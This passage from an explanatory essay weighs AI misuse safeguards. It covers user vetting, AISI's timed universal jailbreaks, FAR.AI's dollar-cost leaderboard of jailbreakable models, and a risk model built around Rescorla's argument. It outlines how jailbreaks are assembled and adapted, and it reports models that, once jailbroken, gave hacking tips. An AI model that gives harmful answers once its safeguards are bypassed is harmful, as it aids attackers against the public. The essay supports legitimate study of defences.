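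Vetting reduces the share of users who are lying. Suppose 10,000 people who say they are security professionals apply, and 50 of them, or one in 200, are lying. If the company turns away 45 of the liars and admits 8,000 of the honest applicants, about one in 1,600 of those it admits is a liar. Under the earlier rule for weighing harm against benefit, the harm of helping a liar could be up to 199 times the benefit of helping an honest user before vetting, and up to 1,600 times after it. The higher limit is enough to justify help with many security tasks, but perhaps not detailed help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic. It makes sense to unlock help in stages, so that a person who tests websites for a living doesn't also get answers about biological viruses.

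The company harmed the 1,950 honest applicants it rejected. A hospital's security team has an employer who can vouch for it, but a freelance tester, a student or a scientist at a little-known laboratory may find it much harder to prove they are honest. Defenders also have to apply before they need help, because an application that took several days would have been useless to Hugging Face's staff when they were dealing with a live attack.

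Vetting can also admit people it should stop, because a qualified person can hide what the work is for, as the researchers in Anthropic's September case studies did. Anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets the same access, which makes these accounts worth stealing. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring vetted users, but with different criteria for raising an alert, since questions about exploits are routine for a penetration tester.

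### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI, the British institute, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it compared the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack to jailbreak the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new attack for the later one. By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

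The time needed to break a model depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, described one model that took about five hours to break on biology and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards, not to smarter models. AISI's data from a public attack competition supports this, since differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance.

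Chatbot safeguards against malicious computer security requests had become harder to break by 2026, but AISI still broke them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious security request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to the security firm Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for computer security requests in every round of GPT-5.6 testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

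Few attackers have AISI's advantages. For AISI's tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed, and let AISI see the safety monitors' reasoning. AISI could also switch off some safeguards to study the others. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

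FAR.AI, the safety organisation that repeated the BBC's bomb test, measures the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them in two ways. A program put together 1,000 jailbreaks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects:

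| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok 4.5's resistance to jailbreaks also varied by subject. In computer security, the cost fell to $24. In biology, ten of the expert's jailbreaks had been universal against Grok 4.3, but none was against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker, so its developer had apparently concentrated on biology.

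The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.6 are compatible with AISI's success because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, whereas AISI's experts adjust theirs in response to the model's replies. In February 2026, AISI also published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left that method out because it needs many attempts against each model and costs much more to run.

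The dollar figures are useful for ranking the models, but they don't show what a jailbreak would cost a novice, because they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skill to build. However, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that some of the building blocks were public and could be found in about 15 minutes of searching. In a check against human judgement, the automatic scoring also missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers, so the weak models may be weaker than the table shows.

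### Skilled attackers and everyone else

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), internet security engineer Eric Rescorla argues that it "is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users." He considers safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" but says attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. They can also run an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, if they supply their own computers and accept somewhat weaker results. He advises governments to concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse.

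The evidence supports him on skilled attackers. AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, and open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI argues that strong safeguards are valuable even if they only delay attackers. If safeguards keep a new ability out of most attackers' reach for six months, defenders can use it first, for example to find and repair flaws in their own software. This argument is stronger for software, which companies can repair in weeks, than for biology, where building laboratories and stockpiling vaccines takes years.

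Rescorla also gives too little weight to the people whom safeguards are most likely to stop. The hacker who broke into 14 companies had little skill, and the teenager who researched a stabbing used an ordinary chatbot for months. Neither was likely to spend seven hours inventing a jailbreak, and running a large open-weight model takes hardware that few teenagers own. But an expert who does spend seven hours can post the jailbreak online, where thousands of novices can use it. Jailbreaking therefore stays hard for unskilled users only if companies quickly find and block posted jailbreaks and their close variants.

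It also stays high only if every popular chatbot is hard to break. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 50 are skilled, and that each skilled one is 20 times as likely to cause serious harm as an unskilled one. In units of one unskilled attacker, the total risk is

50 × 20 + 950 = 1,950

If safeguards stop none of the skilled attackers and 80% of the others, they remove 760 units, or 39% of the risk. If half of the people they stop then succeed with a chatbot that has weaker safeguards, the reduction drops to 19%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how safeguards can be worth having even if Rescorla is right that they fail against the most dangerous people. It also suggests that raising the weakest chatbots' safeguards to the standard of the strongest would help more than improving the strongest further. Most of the risk in the example comes from skilled attackers,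 whom the safeguards don't stop, so governments would still need the measures Rescorla favours that work whichever model the attacker used, such as faster software repair and checks on orders for dangerous materials.
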